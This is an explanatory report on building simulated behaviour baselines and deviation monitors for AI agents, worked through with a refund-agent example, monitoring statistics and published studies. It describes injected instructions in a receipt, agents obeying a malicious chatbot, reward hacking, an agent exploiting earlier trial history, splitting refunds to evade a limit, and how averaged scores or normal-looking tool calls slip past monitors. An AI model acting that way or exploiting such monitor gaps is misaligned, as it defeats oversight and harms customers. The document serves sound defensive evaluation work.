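# Simulated Behaviour Baselines for AI Agents Before Deployment

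## What a simulated behaviour baseline is

A simulated behaviour baseline is a record of how an AI agent acts over many runs in an artificial environment. Before release, the agent's developer writes tasks, invents customers and builds copies of the tools the agent will later use, then lets the agent work while software records every step. A mistaken payment in this environment loses no real money. The recorded runs show what the agent usually does, and the developer can compare them with later runs, either of a new version in the same environment or of the released agent working with real people.

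### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that the word has no agreed definition. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. An agent can look up a customer's order and send a refund, while a chatbot can only explain how refunds work. Each action an agent takes on its environment, such as a database query, shell command, email or payment, is a tool call. It matters a good deal whether a tool only reads data or also changes it.

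A trajectory is the ordered record of one run: the request, the agent's tool calls and messages, and the responses it received. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a useful baseline records both the trajectory and the outcome. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent means testing the model together with the software around it. A baseline therefore belongs to one combination of model, instructions and tools. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, the manual for a commercial simulator, requires a frozen snapshot of that combination before any simulation starts.

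Google Cloud's procedure is a fair example of how the recording works. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool definitions and writes test cases. Each case has an opening message and a hidden plan that sets out what the simulated user wants and how to react if the agent asks questions. A language model then plays the user, for up to five turns by default, and the system stores the inputs, responses and tool calls. A developer can do this before a product has any customers. However, test cases derived from the agent's own instructions will tend to cover situations that whoever wrote them already had in mind.

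One run per task is too few, because a language model samples its output and the same request can lead to different actions. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early simulated test of retail and airline service agents, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight straight successes would have occurred about 2% of the time (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). The measured figure is far higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. GPT-4o is long out of date, but a baseline for a newer agent can still have an average success rate that doesn't describe any of its tasks.

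### One refund agent in three conditions

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It can verify a customer's identity, look up orders, pay refunds of up to 100 dollars each, send confirmations and pass a case to a human colleague. (The outline follows one of Anthropic's worked examples.)

A normal condition is a simulated run with an ordinary task, no hazard and no attacker. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a faulty water bottle, and the agent checks her identity, finds the order, issues the refund and confirms it. Such runs can still go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes *τ-bench* as well suited to studying reliability because agents doing customer service give wrong information, break policies and leave transactions unfinished even when nothing provokes them to.

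In a safety condition there is still no attacker, but the developer has planted a hazard that the agent should handle. Suppose the payment service times out just after the agent sends a refund. The agent cannot tell whether the customer has her money, so trying again may pay her twice, and telling her the refund went through may be false. A careful agent checks the state of the order first or hands the case to a colleague.

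An adversarial condition adds someone who tries to make the agent misbehave. For example, the customer uploads a receipt on which she claims, in tiny print addressed to the agent, that a manager has approved a 95-dollar refund on each of her last ten orders. An attack that places instructions in material the agent will read is called indirect prompt injection.

The distinction between the safety and adversarial conditions matters in practice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends separate sandboxes to measure whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and whether somebody can induce it to bypass its safeguards. The revised May 2026 edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes a joint trial in which Google and several Singapore agencies encountered both problems. An agent that helped with applications for social assistance often included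 unnecessary personal details, though nobody was attacking it. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received. In another part of the trial, a malicious chatbot told an agent that was testing it to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. More specific instructions might fix the oversharing. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites, among other controls, to protect against the malicious chatbot.

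### Four uses

Developers use simulated behaviour baselines for four purposes, and a collection of runs that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

The most familiar use of a baseline is the release gate, where the developer uses the simulated runs to decide whether to release the agent at all. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate with three possible verdicts (approved, conditional, rejected) that applies to one version of the agent. A gate needs a pass mark set in advance by the developer and scenarios that include dangerous situations, however rare. Such coverage is hard to get. Tuan and Sanyal generated scenarios from formal descriptions of the rules in banking, insurance, health care and financial technology. Their method covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method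 based on customer personas. Even the better method left more than half of the requirements untested, so a pass gives no evidence about whether the agent meets those requirements.

Comparing versions is a more modest aim. The developer runs the old agent and the new one on the same tasks and looks for differences. It is most important to keep everything else the same, with identical tools and a clean environment for every run. Anthropic found that on some internal tests Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials. The tasks don't need to resemble real use very closely, because a sudden drop in performance on an artificial task is still a sign that something has changed. IMDA's triggers for a review (model updates, modified tools, a shift in the business) are also good times to rerun the comparison.

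A forecast estimates how often something will go wrong after release, so the simulation must resemble real use. The simulated situations must occur in roughly the proportions in which users will produce them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) get these proportions at OpenAI by drawing a uniform sample of past conversations with an existing model and having the unreleased model write the next response, a method they call deployment simulation. Prompts chosen for their difficulty don't directly give the rate of a problem in real use. The simulated tools must also respond as the real ones would, a property called environment fidelity. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 put one misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the later figure was 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the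 simulated and real environments.

The remaining use of a baseline is as an alarm. While the agent is working, software compares each run with a reference baseline, which is a summary of the simulated trajectories, and flags the run if its distance from the baseline exceeds a set threshold. *Agent Drift* (2026) tests a simple version of this idea, only in simulation, using the first 20 interactions of each of 847 office, finance and compliance workflows as the baseline for that workflow's later interactions. An alarm needs signals that the developer can collect both in simulation and in real use. It also needs a wide sample of acceptable behaviour, because a legitimate approach that never came up in simulation will look abnormal. Agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not anticipate, which is why Anthropic advises against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls.

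A collection full of attacks is useful for a gate but would badly distort a forecast. Keeping the same bank of tasks works well for comparing versions, but over time the tasks stop reflecting what real users ask for.

### Baseline and specification

A baseline describes what the agent did, unlike a specification, which states what the agent should do and holds whether or not any run has ever complied with it.

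Tuan and Sanyal's version of a specification shows how its form differs from a baseline's. It consists of a set of permitted actions Π, a domain Σ in which the agent may work, safety properties Φ that must always hold, regulatory rules Γ, and a setting for how much the agent may do without approval. A trajectory complies only if, at every step, the action is in Π, the task is within Σ, and every property in Φ and rule in Γ is satisfied. The test does not compare the trajectory with other runs. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies the same principle in a simulation of casualties, landing zones and planned routes. Monitors check the agent against stated obligations, and because the world is simulated, they can try a proposed action on a shadow copy, evaluate the result and roll it back before the action takes effect.

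Suppose the refund agent has a fault that makes it skip the identity check in all 1,000 simulated runs. Paying strangers is then part of the baseline, so a released agent that pays strangers shows no deviation. Worse, the alarm will go off when the developer repairs the fault, because verifying identity is now unusual.

Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the bank's own process, to screen new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two people on a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for romanising names dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese ones. Comparing the agent's answers with the sanctions list exposes this fault, but comparing the agent with its own past behaviour would not have, because the rule does the same thing every time.

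A specification does not make the baseline redundant, because specifications can miss violations. The automatic check in *τ-bench* compares the database at the end of a run with the one correct result, and Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass it after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's written policy requires. A specification can also count a helpful solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off. And nobody can write a rule against behaviour that nobody has thought of. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. No rule prohibits long routes, but a person would want to look at that one, and only a record of ordinary routes would show that it is unusual.

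Using both is sensible, but few people have combined them so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review, finds that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and simulation evidence. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) does propose a combined system, which runs a bank of 50 to 100 scenarios before release, then checks live behaviour for policy violations and gradual drift. The paper includes a plan for validating the system but no results.

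### Why three conditions need three references

Pooling all the simulated runs into one large reference is a problem because the right behaviour differs between conditions. The refund agent should pay an honest customer, but under attack it should refuse, ask or stop.

Suppose the agent declines to pay in 2% of normal runs and 90% of adversarial runs, and the developer pools equal numbers of each. The pooled refusal rate is 46%. If one in 1,000 real conversations is an attack, the expected refusal rate in use is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 90%, or about 2.1%. The pooled rate is much higher because the developer chose to make half of the simulated runs attacks. If the agent began refusing to pay 40% of honest customers, its behaviour would still look normal compared with the pooled rate.

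Separate references avoid this problem but create another. In simulation the developer knows which condition applies, having planted the receipt, but a monitor in real use has only the trajectory. If the agent obeys the tiny print for just one order, it verifies the customer, looks up the order, pays 95 dollars and confirms, which are the same tool calls as in a normal run. The run is unusual only compared with other runs under attack, in which the agent mostly refused, and the monitor has no label identifying that as the relevant comparison. If the monitor accepts any run that fits at least one of the three references, the successful attack passes as a normal refund. If it requires a fit with all three, it will flag nearly everything. It can try to infer the condition from the content of the receipt, but that requires detecting the attack, which was the original problem.

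### Failures of a new kind

The central question about simulated baselines is what a developer can learn from a record of past runs about novel failures. A novel failure is a harmful course of action of a kind that did not occur in the simulated runs, or that nobody recognised in them. Novel failures are central because a developer can write a rule against a known failure or test for it directly.

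Suppose a customer who is owed nothing demands 400 dollars, and the refund agent pays it as four refunds of 100 dollars each and so stays within its limit. No simulated run looked like this. The case will stand out if the baseline includes the number of payments per case, but not if it includes only which tools the agent used, because the agent used the payment tool in almost every normal run. A flag would show only that the case is unfamiliar. A customer who had properly returned four items would produce the same pattern, so a person would have to read the case to tell the two apart.

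There is at least one documented example of the other sort of novelty, behaviour that appeared in the runs but that nobody recognised. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 encountered "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success through a shortcut that the developer did not intend). Williams and colleagues later showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. Finding it would have required searching the simulated runs for misbehaviour that was not yet on any list.

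## How a baseline is built from simulated runs

A simulated run can reveal an unfamiliar failure only if the scenario makes it possible for the agent to fail that way and the record includes the details needed to detect it. Both depend on choices the developer makes while building the baseline, from the first list of tools to the alert threshold.

### From a list of tools to a set of scenarios

The developer first lists the agent's tools and permissions, including what each tool can change. For the refund agent, the list would show that the lookup tool only reads data and the payment tool pays up to 100 dollars at a time. It would also show no limit on the number of payments per case, which is how the agent could pay 400 dollars to a customer who was owed nothing.

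In AGENTSAFE, Khan and colleagues turn this list into a risk register, a table that pairs each capability with a risk and an example of how it could go wrong. Their example is a diagnostic agent in a hospital. Its access to patient records means it could leak identifiable details while summarising a case, and its link to insurers means an attacker's text could make it misreport a patient's eligibility. Cooperation between agents has its own entry because a doctor's agent and a pharmacist's agent might together authorise a prescription that no human has reviewed.

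The register then guides the writing of scenarios. Khan and colleagues want their bank of 50 to 100 scenarios to span seven domains, from security and privacy to societal impact. That gives about 7 to 14 scenarios per domain, which is few for an agent with many tools. They plan to measure, among other things, how often the safeguards block injected instructions and how often the agent acts on something it made up, and to combine the results into one coverage score. The plan is untested, and it does not connect the scenario bank to the alarm, because the proposed drift detector compares the agent's current goals with its declared objectives and does not use the recorded scenarios.

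Tuan and Sanyal generate scenarios from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, rules and business measures. Their algorithm writes at least two scenarios for each rule, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should notice a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as the 10,000-dollar threshold for reporting transactions in American banking, the algorithm adds cases just above and just below it. It uses the business measures to create ordinary operational tasks, such as calculating an insurer's combined ratio. For each action the agent may take, it also writes adversarial scenarios, such as an attempt to talk the agent into skipping a compliance check. No category covers tool failures, so a developer would have to add the payment timeout by hand.

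Tuan and Sanyal compared the ontology method with three simpler ones, using 450 scenarios per method. One was a bare prompt that gave the language model only the agent's role and industry, another added invented customer personas, and the third supplied passages of the ontology as loose text. The ontology method covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 45% for loose text and 41% for the bare prompt, but its improvement was statistically significant only over the personas. The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. The ontology method exposed 40% of them and the bare prompt 48%. Tuan and Sanyal report no significant difference between the methods in fault detection, which suggests that scenarios can mention more rules without triggering more faults.

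Even the favourable results warrant caution. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist used as the standard. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment, although the lead over personas reappeared when two other models wrote them. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this, and also concede that a regulation missing from the ontology creates a systematic blind spot, which matters most for novel failures.

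### Simulated users, simulated tools and repeated runs

Each scenario needs a simulated customer for the agent to talk to and simulated tools for it to use. The developer can script the customer's lines or give a language model a role to play, as Google Cloud does. A simulated tool may be a stub (a few lines of code that always return the same answer), a working copy of the real software filled with invented data, or a language model that imitates the tool's replies. A stub is easy to write, but it won't time out or return two customers with the same name unless somebody programs it to. The environment must also keep track of what the agent changes. If the agent pays a refund and the simulated order still shows the full balance, a second refund will look legitimate to the agent, and the developer will record a fault in the simulator as the agent's behaviour.

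Because the agent's choices vary, the developer runs each scenario several times, restoring the database between runs. A shortcut that the agent takes in one run out of 20 has only about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The developer still needs different scenarios, because even a thousand runs of the water-bottle refund would only show how the agent handles refunds for faulty water bottles, not how it handles a customer who wants to return four items.

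Developers can use a formula to decide when to stop collecting runs. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) record an agent's runs before deployment and use them to estimate the probability that it will stay safe. They collect runs until, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value, where the developer chooses both δ and ε. Small errors in individual steps can add up over a long run, and the more the process amplifies them, the more runs are required. In Wang and Wei's driving simulations, the amplification factor was 10 million or more, which made the required number of runs impractical, so they collected 30 runs per scenario and gave up the formal guarantee.

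The guarantee also depends on how the inputs for the runs are chosen. By default, Wang and Wei draw inputs uniformly, so a rare situation counts as much as a common one. The estimate therefore does not predict behaviour in real use unless the developer draws situations in the proportions in which they really occur.

### What each encoding discards

A trajectory can contain thousands of words, and no two trajectories are identical. To compare them, the developer converts each one into a shorter form, called an encoding. The encoding determines which differences between runs the baseline can include.

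The simplest encoding keeps the tool names in the order the agent called them. It discards everything inside the calls, including the amounts, recipients and replies. It can also be too strict about order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can arrange them in either order. *TraceAegis* therefore uses recorded normal runs to sort the tools into levels, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. An agent still breaks the order of the levels if it calls a department's tool before analysing the symptoms.

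Keeping the arguments (the values the agent passes to a tool) makes more failures visible. In the same clinic, an agent might send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The calls are in a normal order, but the department is wrong for foot pain. Liu and colleagues add a separate check for such cases. Both of their checks need only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log without access to prompts or reasoning. They tested the method on a benchmark with a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, and it caught most of the abnormal runs. They also tested it on attacks by a technology company's own security testers.

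Most arguments are new. Every order has its own number, so an alarm for unseen numbers would go off every time. The developer has to record relations instead, such as whether the refund goes to the account that paid for the order. Wang and Wei do this systematically by reducing each moment of a run to a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. For a household agent, the questions might be whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The encoding discards anything the questions don't cover, but adding questions leaves fewer examples of each combination of answers. Ten questions allow up to 1,024 combinations, and the recorded runs may contain only a handful of examples of each.

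For agents that write code or operate a computer, tool names are nearly useless, because a single tool that runs shell commands can list a folder or delete it. A more informative record lists the files the agent opened or changed and the hosts (other machines) it contacted. This record also covers actions inside a script that the agent wrote and then ran, but it usually leaves out the content. For example, an agent contacts the same host whether it sends a private document or a meeting invitation through the company's normal mail server.

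A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings let the developer include the whole conversation without deciding in advance what matters, but they tend to lose exact detail. For example, two payments whose account numbers differ by one digit can have almost the same embedding, even if one goes to a stranger. The embedding of a harmless conversation about a new product may also be far from everything in the baseline just because the subject is new.

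Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They may contain information that never appears in the agent's words or actions. However, a developer who uses a model through an external service usually can't see them, and activations from one model can't serve as a reference for another. There are also so many activations that the developer has to compress them, and the baseline lacks whatever information the compression removes.

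*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework written at the bank Barclays, records an agent's plans, changes of goal and memory reads along with its tool calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that coverage depends on the software around the agent, since some agent toolkits expose little more than the actions. If a developer builds part of a baseline from plans recorded in the laboratory and then deploys the agent where its plans can't be logged, that part of the baseline is useless.

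### The refund agent in numbers

A small example shows what happens between the encoding and the alarm. To keep the arithmetic short, the refund agent in this example has no identity check, but it has a tool that checks the shop's refund policy. The developer records 1,000 normal runs and encodes only the order in which the agent calls its tools.

The agent always starts with a lookup. In 995 of 1,000 runs it then checks the policy (probability 0.995), and in the other 5 it goes straight to the refund (0.005). After a policy check, it pays a refund with probability 0.60, hands the case to a human with probability 0.25, or emails the customer with probability 0.15. It always sends an email after a refund, and a run ends when the agent sends an email or hands the case to a human. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the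 current step. The chain therefore discards some of the order of steps, so after a refund it keeps no record of whether the agent checked the policy.

The deviation score is the average surprise per transition. For a run with n transitions, whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ,

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

The less probable a step is, the more it adds to the sum, and a step with probability 1 adds nothing. For the usual refund, the score is −(ln 0.995 + ln 0.60 + ln 1.00) / 3, or 0.17. A step that never occurred in the simulated runs would have a probability of zero and make the score infinite, so the developer assigns every such step a minimum probability, here 0.001.

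To set the alert threshold, the developer needs acceptable runs that were not used to estimate the probabilities. The original 1,000 runs contain no steps that are new to the baseline, so using them would underestimate how often the alarm will go off. Holding out entire scenarios works best, because ten repeats of one scenario resemble each other closely. Someone also has to decide which of the held-out runs are acceptable. If these acceptable runs follow the same routes in the same proportions as the original runs, the 99th percentile of their scores is 0.95, and the developer makes that the threshold.

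| Run | Transition probabilities | Score | Alarm above 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, policy check, refund, email | 0.995, 0.60, 1.00 | 0.17 | No |
| The same run, but with the wrong account | 0.995, 0.60, 1.00 | 0.17 | No |
| Lookup, policy check, human | 0.995, 0.25 | 0.70 | No |
| Lookup, policy check, email | 0.995, 0.15 | 0.95 | No |
| Lookup, refund, email | 0.005, 1.00 | 2.65 | Yes |
| Lookup, policy check, four refunds, email | 0.995, 0.60, 0.001 three times, 1.00 | 3.5 | Yes |
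| Lookup, human | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes |

The alarm catches the refund without a policy check. It also catches the four refunds of 100 dollars, because no recorded run contained two refunds in a row. But it misses the refund to the wrong account, which has the lowest score in the table. The highest score belongs to a run in which the agent passed a case directly to a human colleague, perhaps because the customer asked for one. This hand-off is harmless but never came up in simulation. Among the wrong account, the skipped policy check and the hand-off, the most harmful run has the lowest score and the least harmful has the highest. No other threshold would fix this, because one high enough to let the hand-off pass would also let the skipped check pass.

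A better encoding would help detect refunds to the wrong account. If the developer distinguishes refunds to the original account from refunds to any other, and all 1,000 recorded runs used the original account, the bad refund becomes an unseen step and scores at least 2.3. But the developer has to think of that distinction beforehand, and could then write a rule that blocks refunds to other accounts, which doesn't require a baseline.

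The minimum probability produces the highest score in the table. Wang and Wei avoid zero probabilities by adding one to the count of every transition that the domain allows. They keep physically impossible transitions at zero, such as a crashed car going on to arrive at its destination undamaged. If four tools could follow the lookup, their method would give an unseen step a probability of 1/1,004 after 1,000 runs, close to the 0.001 used here. After 30 runs the probability would be 1/34, and the same hand-off would score 3.5. The score of an unseen step therefore depends partly on how many runs the developer recorded.

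Averaging can also hide a bad step among the routine ones in a long run, even if the agent isn't trying to hide it. If a run has six transitions, and one is the skipped policy check while the other five are certain, the score is 5.30/6, or 0.88, and no alarm goes off. Scoring each run by its most surprising step avoids this, but long runs then set off more false alarms because they have more chances for something odd to happen.

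### The chance of harm, and changes across many runs

The same kind of chain can also estimate how likely a run is to end badly. Wang and Wei have experts label certain states as unsafe, then calculate the probability that the agent will never enter one of them from its current state. In their household example, an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe, which is below the 0.90 threshold, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. This method would not flag the refund agent's direct hand-off to a human if no unsafe state can be reached from it. A drawback is that experts must name the unsafe states in advance.

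Wang and Wei tested the method in simulation, on a driving system that doesn't use a language model and on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour in the household tasks by about 65%, but the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal in some driving scenarios. In one, the monitor gave 0.34 seconds' notice of a collision at a threshold of 0.3 and almost 24 seconds at 0.7. *SafetyDrift* (2026) also estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from which the run cannot return, and finds that the point of no return depends on the type of task, which is a reason to build a separate chain for each type.

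The developer cannot detect a change in how often the agent takes each route by scoring runs individually. If the refund agent starts handing 55% of checked cases to humans instead of 25%, and refunding 30% instead of 60%, every run still follows a familiar route and scores 0.95 or lower. To detect the change, the developer has to compare a group of recent runs with the baseline.

In MI9, Wang and colleagues make this comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the proportions in the baseline, Q the recent proportions and M the average of the two. The divergence is

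JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible actions. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. For the change in the refund agent it is 0.054, and the developer would have to know how much the figure normally varies from week to week before treating that as an alarm. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues, so that an agent with a new assignment doesn't look faulty just for behaving differently. For response times and other continuous measurements it uses a standard statistical test of whether recent and earlier values come from the same population.

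MI9 learns its baselines mostly while the agent is operating, starting with cautious thresholds or a baseline borrowed from an agent with a similar goal. Simulated runs could provide a baseline from the start, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They evaluated the framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, of which 362 contained no attack. Language models wrote the scenarios, the agents' supposed actions and the monitoring logs, and a language model scored the results, so no agent was run. The reported detection rate of 99.8% is for the whole framework, including its permission checks and rules about the order of events, so it is weak evidence of how well the comparison with a baseline works. Their "false positive rate" divides false alarms by all detections, whereas the false alarm rate in this report divides them by all acceptable runs. Their calculation makes the framework look better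 because almost two thirds of the test scenarios are attacks.

### Keeping the baseline current

A baseline expires when the agent's model, instructions or tools change. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate also lapses if the ontology changes. The developer should store the agent's instructions and tool definitions with the baseline, along with the scenarios, encoding, threshold and simulator version. The developer should also record which model plays the customers, since a more talkative simulated customer will lead an unchanged agent to make different tool calls.

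Praxen is a tool for checking agents, and its developers keep the baselines for its own tests in versioned folders. They froze a new set for Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions to retire the previous set when a new one replaces it.

Before replacing an old baseline, the developer should compare it with the new one and read the runs that differ. Otherwise, a fault introduced by the update will become part of normal behaviour. The developer should rebuild the baseline rather than just add new recordings to the old ones. In Liu and colleagues' method, new runs can add relations between tools but never invalidate relations found earlier. If the shop introduces a mandatory policy check before every refund, refunds without the check will still look acceptable until the developer removes the runs recorded before the change.

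### References taken from a declared policy

A developer can also start from a written policy instead of recorded behaviour. Praxen, an open-source tool released in June by the security company Exabeam (2026), takes this approach. According to Praxen's *Specification*, the developer writes a "Worker Remit" that sets out the agent's mission, the tools it may use, the people it may contact, what it must always or never do, and which actions need approval. A coding agent then compares the remit with the evidence the developer supplies, such as source code, configuration and logs, and marks each rule as verified, partly met, unmet, too vague to check or impossible to enforce.

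Praxen doesn't need to run the agent, so it can find a problem that no simulated run has triggered. If the refund agent's remit limits the total refund per case but the code limits only individual payments, someone who reads both can see the gap before any customer demands 400 dollars. But source code alone is little help in predicting what a language model will choose to do with its permissions, and logs help only after the agent has acted.

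The checker is also a language model, so its findings vary between runs. Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI officer, says in Help Net Security's *Praxen* that the major findings are very stable, and advises teams that need a benchmark to run the analysis several times and report the median and range. Exabeam's evidence for this stability comes from its own test cases. The company also has a commercial interest in the approach. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that Exabeam pitches the tool as a check to run before using its monitoring product, Agent Behavior Analytics.

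AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, combines an agent's declaration of its skills with simulated runs. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), AgentTrust reads the declaration and writes three kinds of test request. A weather agent might be asked for the current weather in Paris, which is part of its job; to schedule a meeting, which is outside its job; and for last winter's snowfall in Boston, which sounds like part of its job but requires historical data. The tools the agent calls for legitimate requests become the baseline, and a language model then checks whether each one fits a declared skill. This check can catch an undeclared tool even if the agent calls it in every run.

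The recorded tool calls show failures that don't appear in the agent's answers. An agent may politely refuse a request after calling a tool it never declared, in which case AgentTrust reduces its entire trust score to zero. An agent may also answer a question about today's weather from memory, without calling any tool. A list of forbidden actions would not catch this, but the missing call stands out against a baseline in which the agent always consulted the weather service. AgentTrust leaves failed tool calls out of the score because they reflect the reliability of the service, not the agent. That is reasonable for checking scope, but it excludes how the agent responds to a failing tool, which is one of the main things a safety condition should test.

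Red Hat gives no detection or false alarm figures for its own tool, and AgentTrust handles only single requests and replies. Red Hat also acknowledges that the language model acting as judge may share the agent's blind spots. Agents with dozens of tools remain an unsolved problem, since legitimate test requests may never lead the agent to use the rarer ones. The agent would then appear to overstep the first time a customer needed one of those tools, like the refund agent that handed a case straight to a human.

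## What statistics and logic allow a baseline to show

Suppose a developer runs the refund agent 3,000 times in simulation and finds no failures. This is good evidence that failures are uncommon in the simulated situations. It is much weaker evidence about how the agent will perform when it handles 100,000 cases a day, partly because a failure too rare to appear in 3,000 runs could still happen every day, and partly because real cases differ from simulated ones.

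### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 100 failures a day at 100,000 runs a day. The developer would need 300,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure a day.

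Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in any realistic number of simulations. A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million runs has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1 million runs (1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095). If the deployed agent handles 100,000 runs a day, the same failure would occur about once every 100 days.

The true rate may be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in further calculations. For example, if the developer checks the 3,000 runs for 20 kinds of failure and finds none, adding the 20 bounds of 1 in 1,000 gives 2%. But the same runs contain no failure of any kind, so the bound on the combined rate of all 20 is still 1 in 1,000.

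In other ways the rule gives the developer too low a bound. If the 3,000 runs are ten repeats of each of 300 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, there are only 300 independent observations and the bound is 1 in 100. The bound is also too low if the developer's checks miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the developer's checks recognise only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), which doubles it when d is one half. For a failure that nobody would recognise, d is zero and no number of runs gives a bound.

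The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the sample. Suppose the payment service times out in one case in 1,000, and the agent then pays the customer twice in 5% of those cases. The overall rate of double payments is 1 in 20,000, or five a day. A random sample of 3,000 cases would include about three timeouts and would probably contain no double payment, so the bound of 1 in 1,000 would be correct. But during an outage that affects half of all cases, the same agent would pay twice in 2.5% of all cases, 25 times the bound.

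### When harmful runs are rare

Rare failures also make alerts hard to use. Suppose 10 of a day's 100,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 0.5% of the acceptable ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is 9/509, or about 1.8%, so a reviewer reads about 56 acceptable runs for each harmful one.

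Catching more of the harmful runs would barely raise the monitor's precision, which would be 2.0% even if it caught all ten. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so precision would be about 2% even if the software caught both intrusions. He assumed the figures for the installation. He also assumed that a security officer would soon stop taking such alarms seriously, based on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security. Beznosov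 (2012), in the university lecture *Intrusion Detection*, draws on Axelsson's work for the practical rule that false alarms should be compared in number with expected intrusions, not with harmless events.

The AUROC, a common measure of detectors, doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful runs are. It is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful run a higher score than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor in the example would normally have an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher, but its precision would still be 1.8%.

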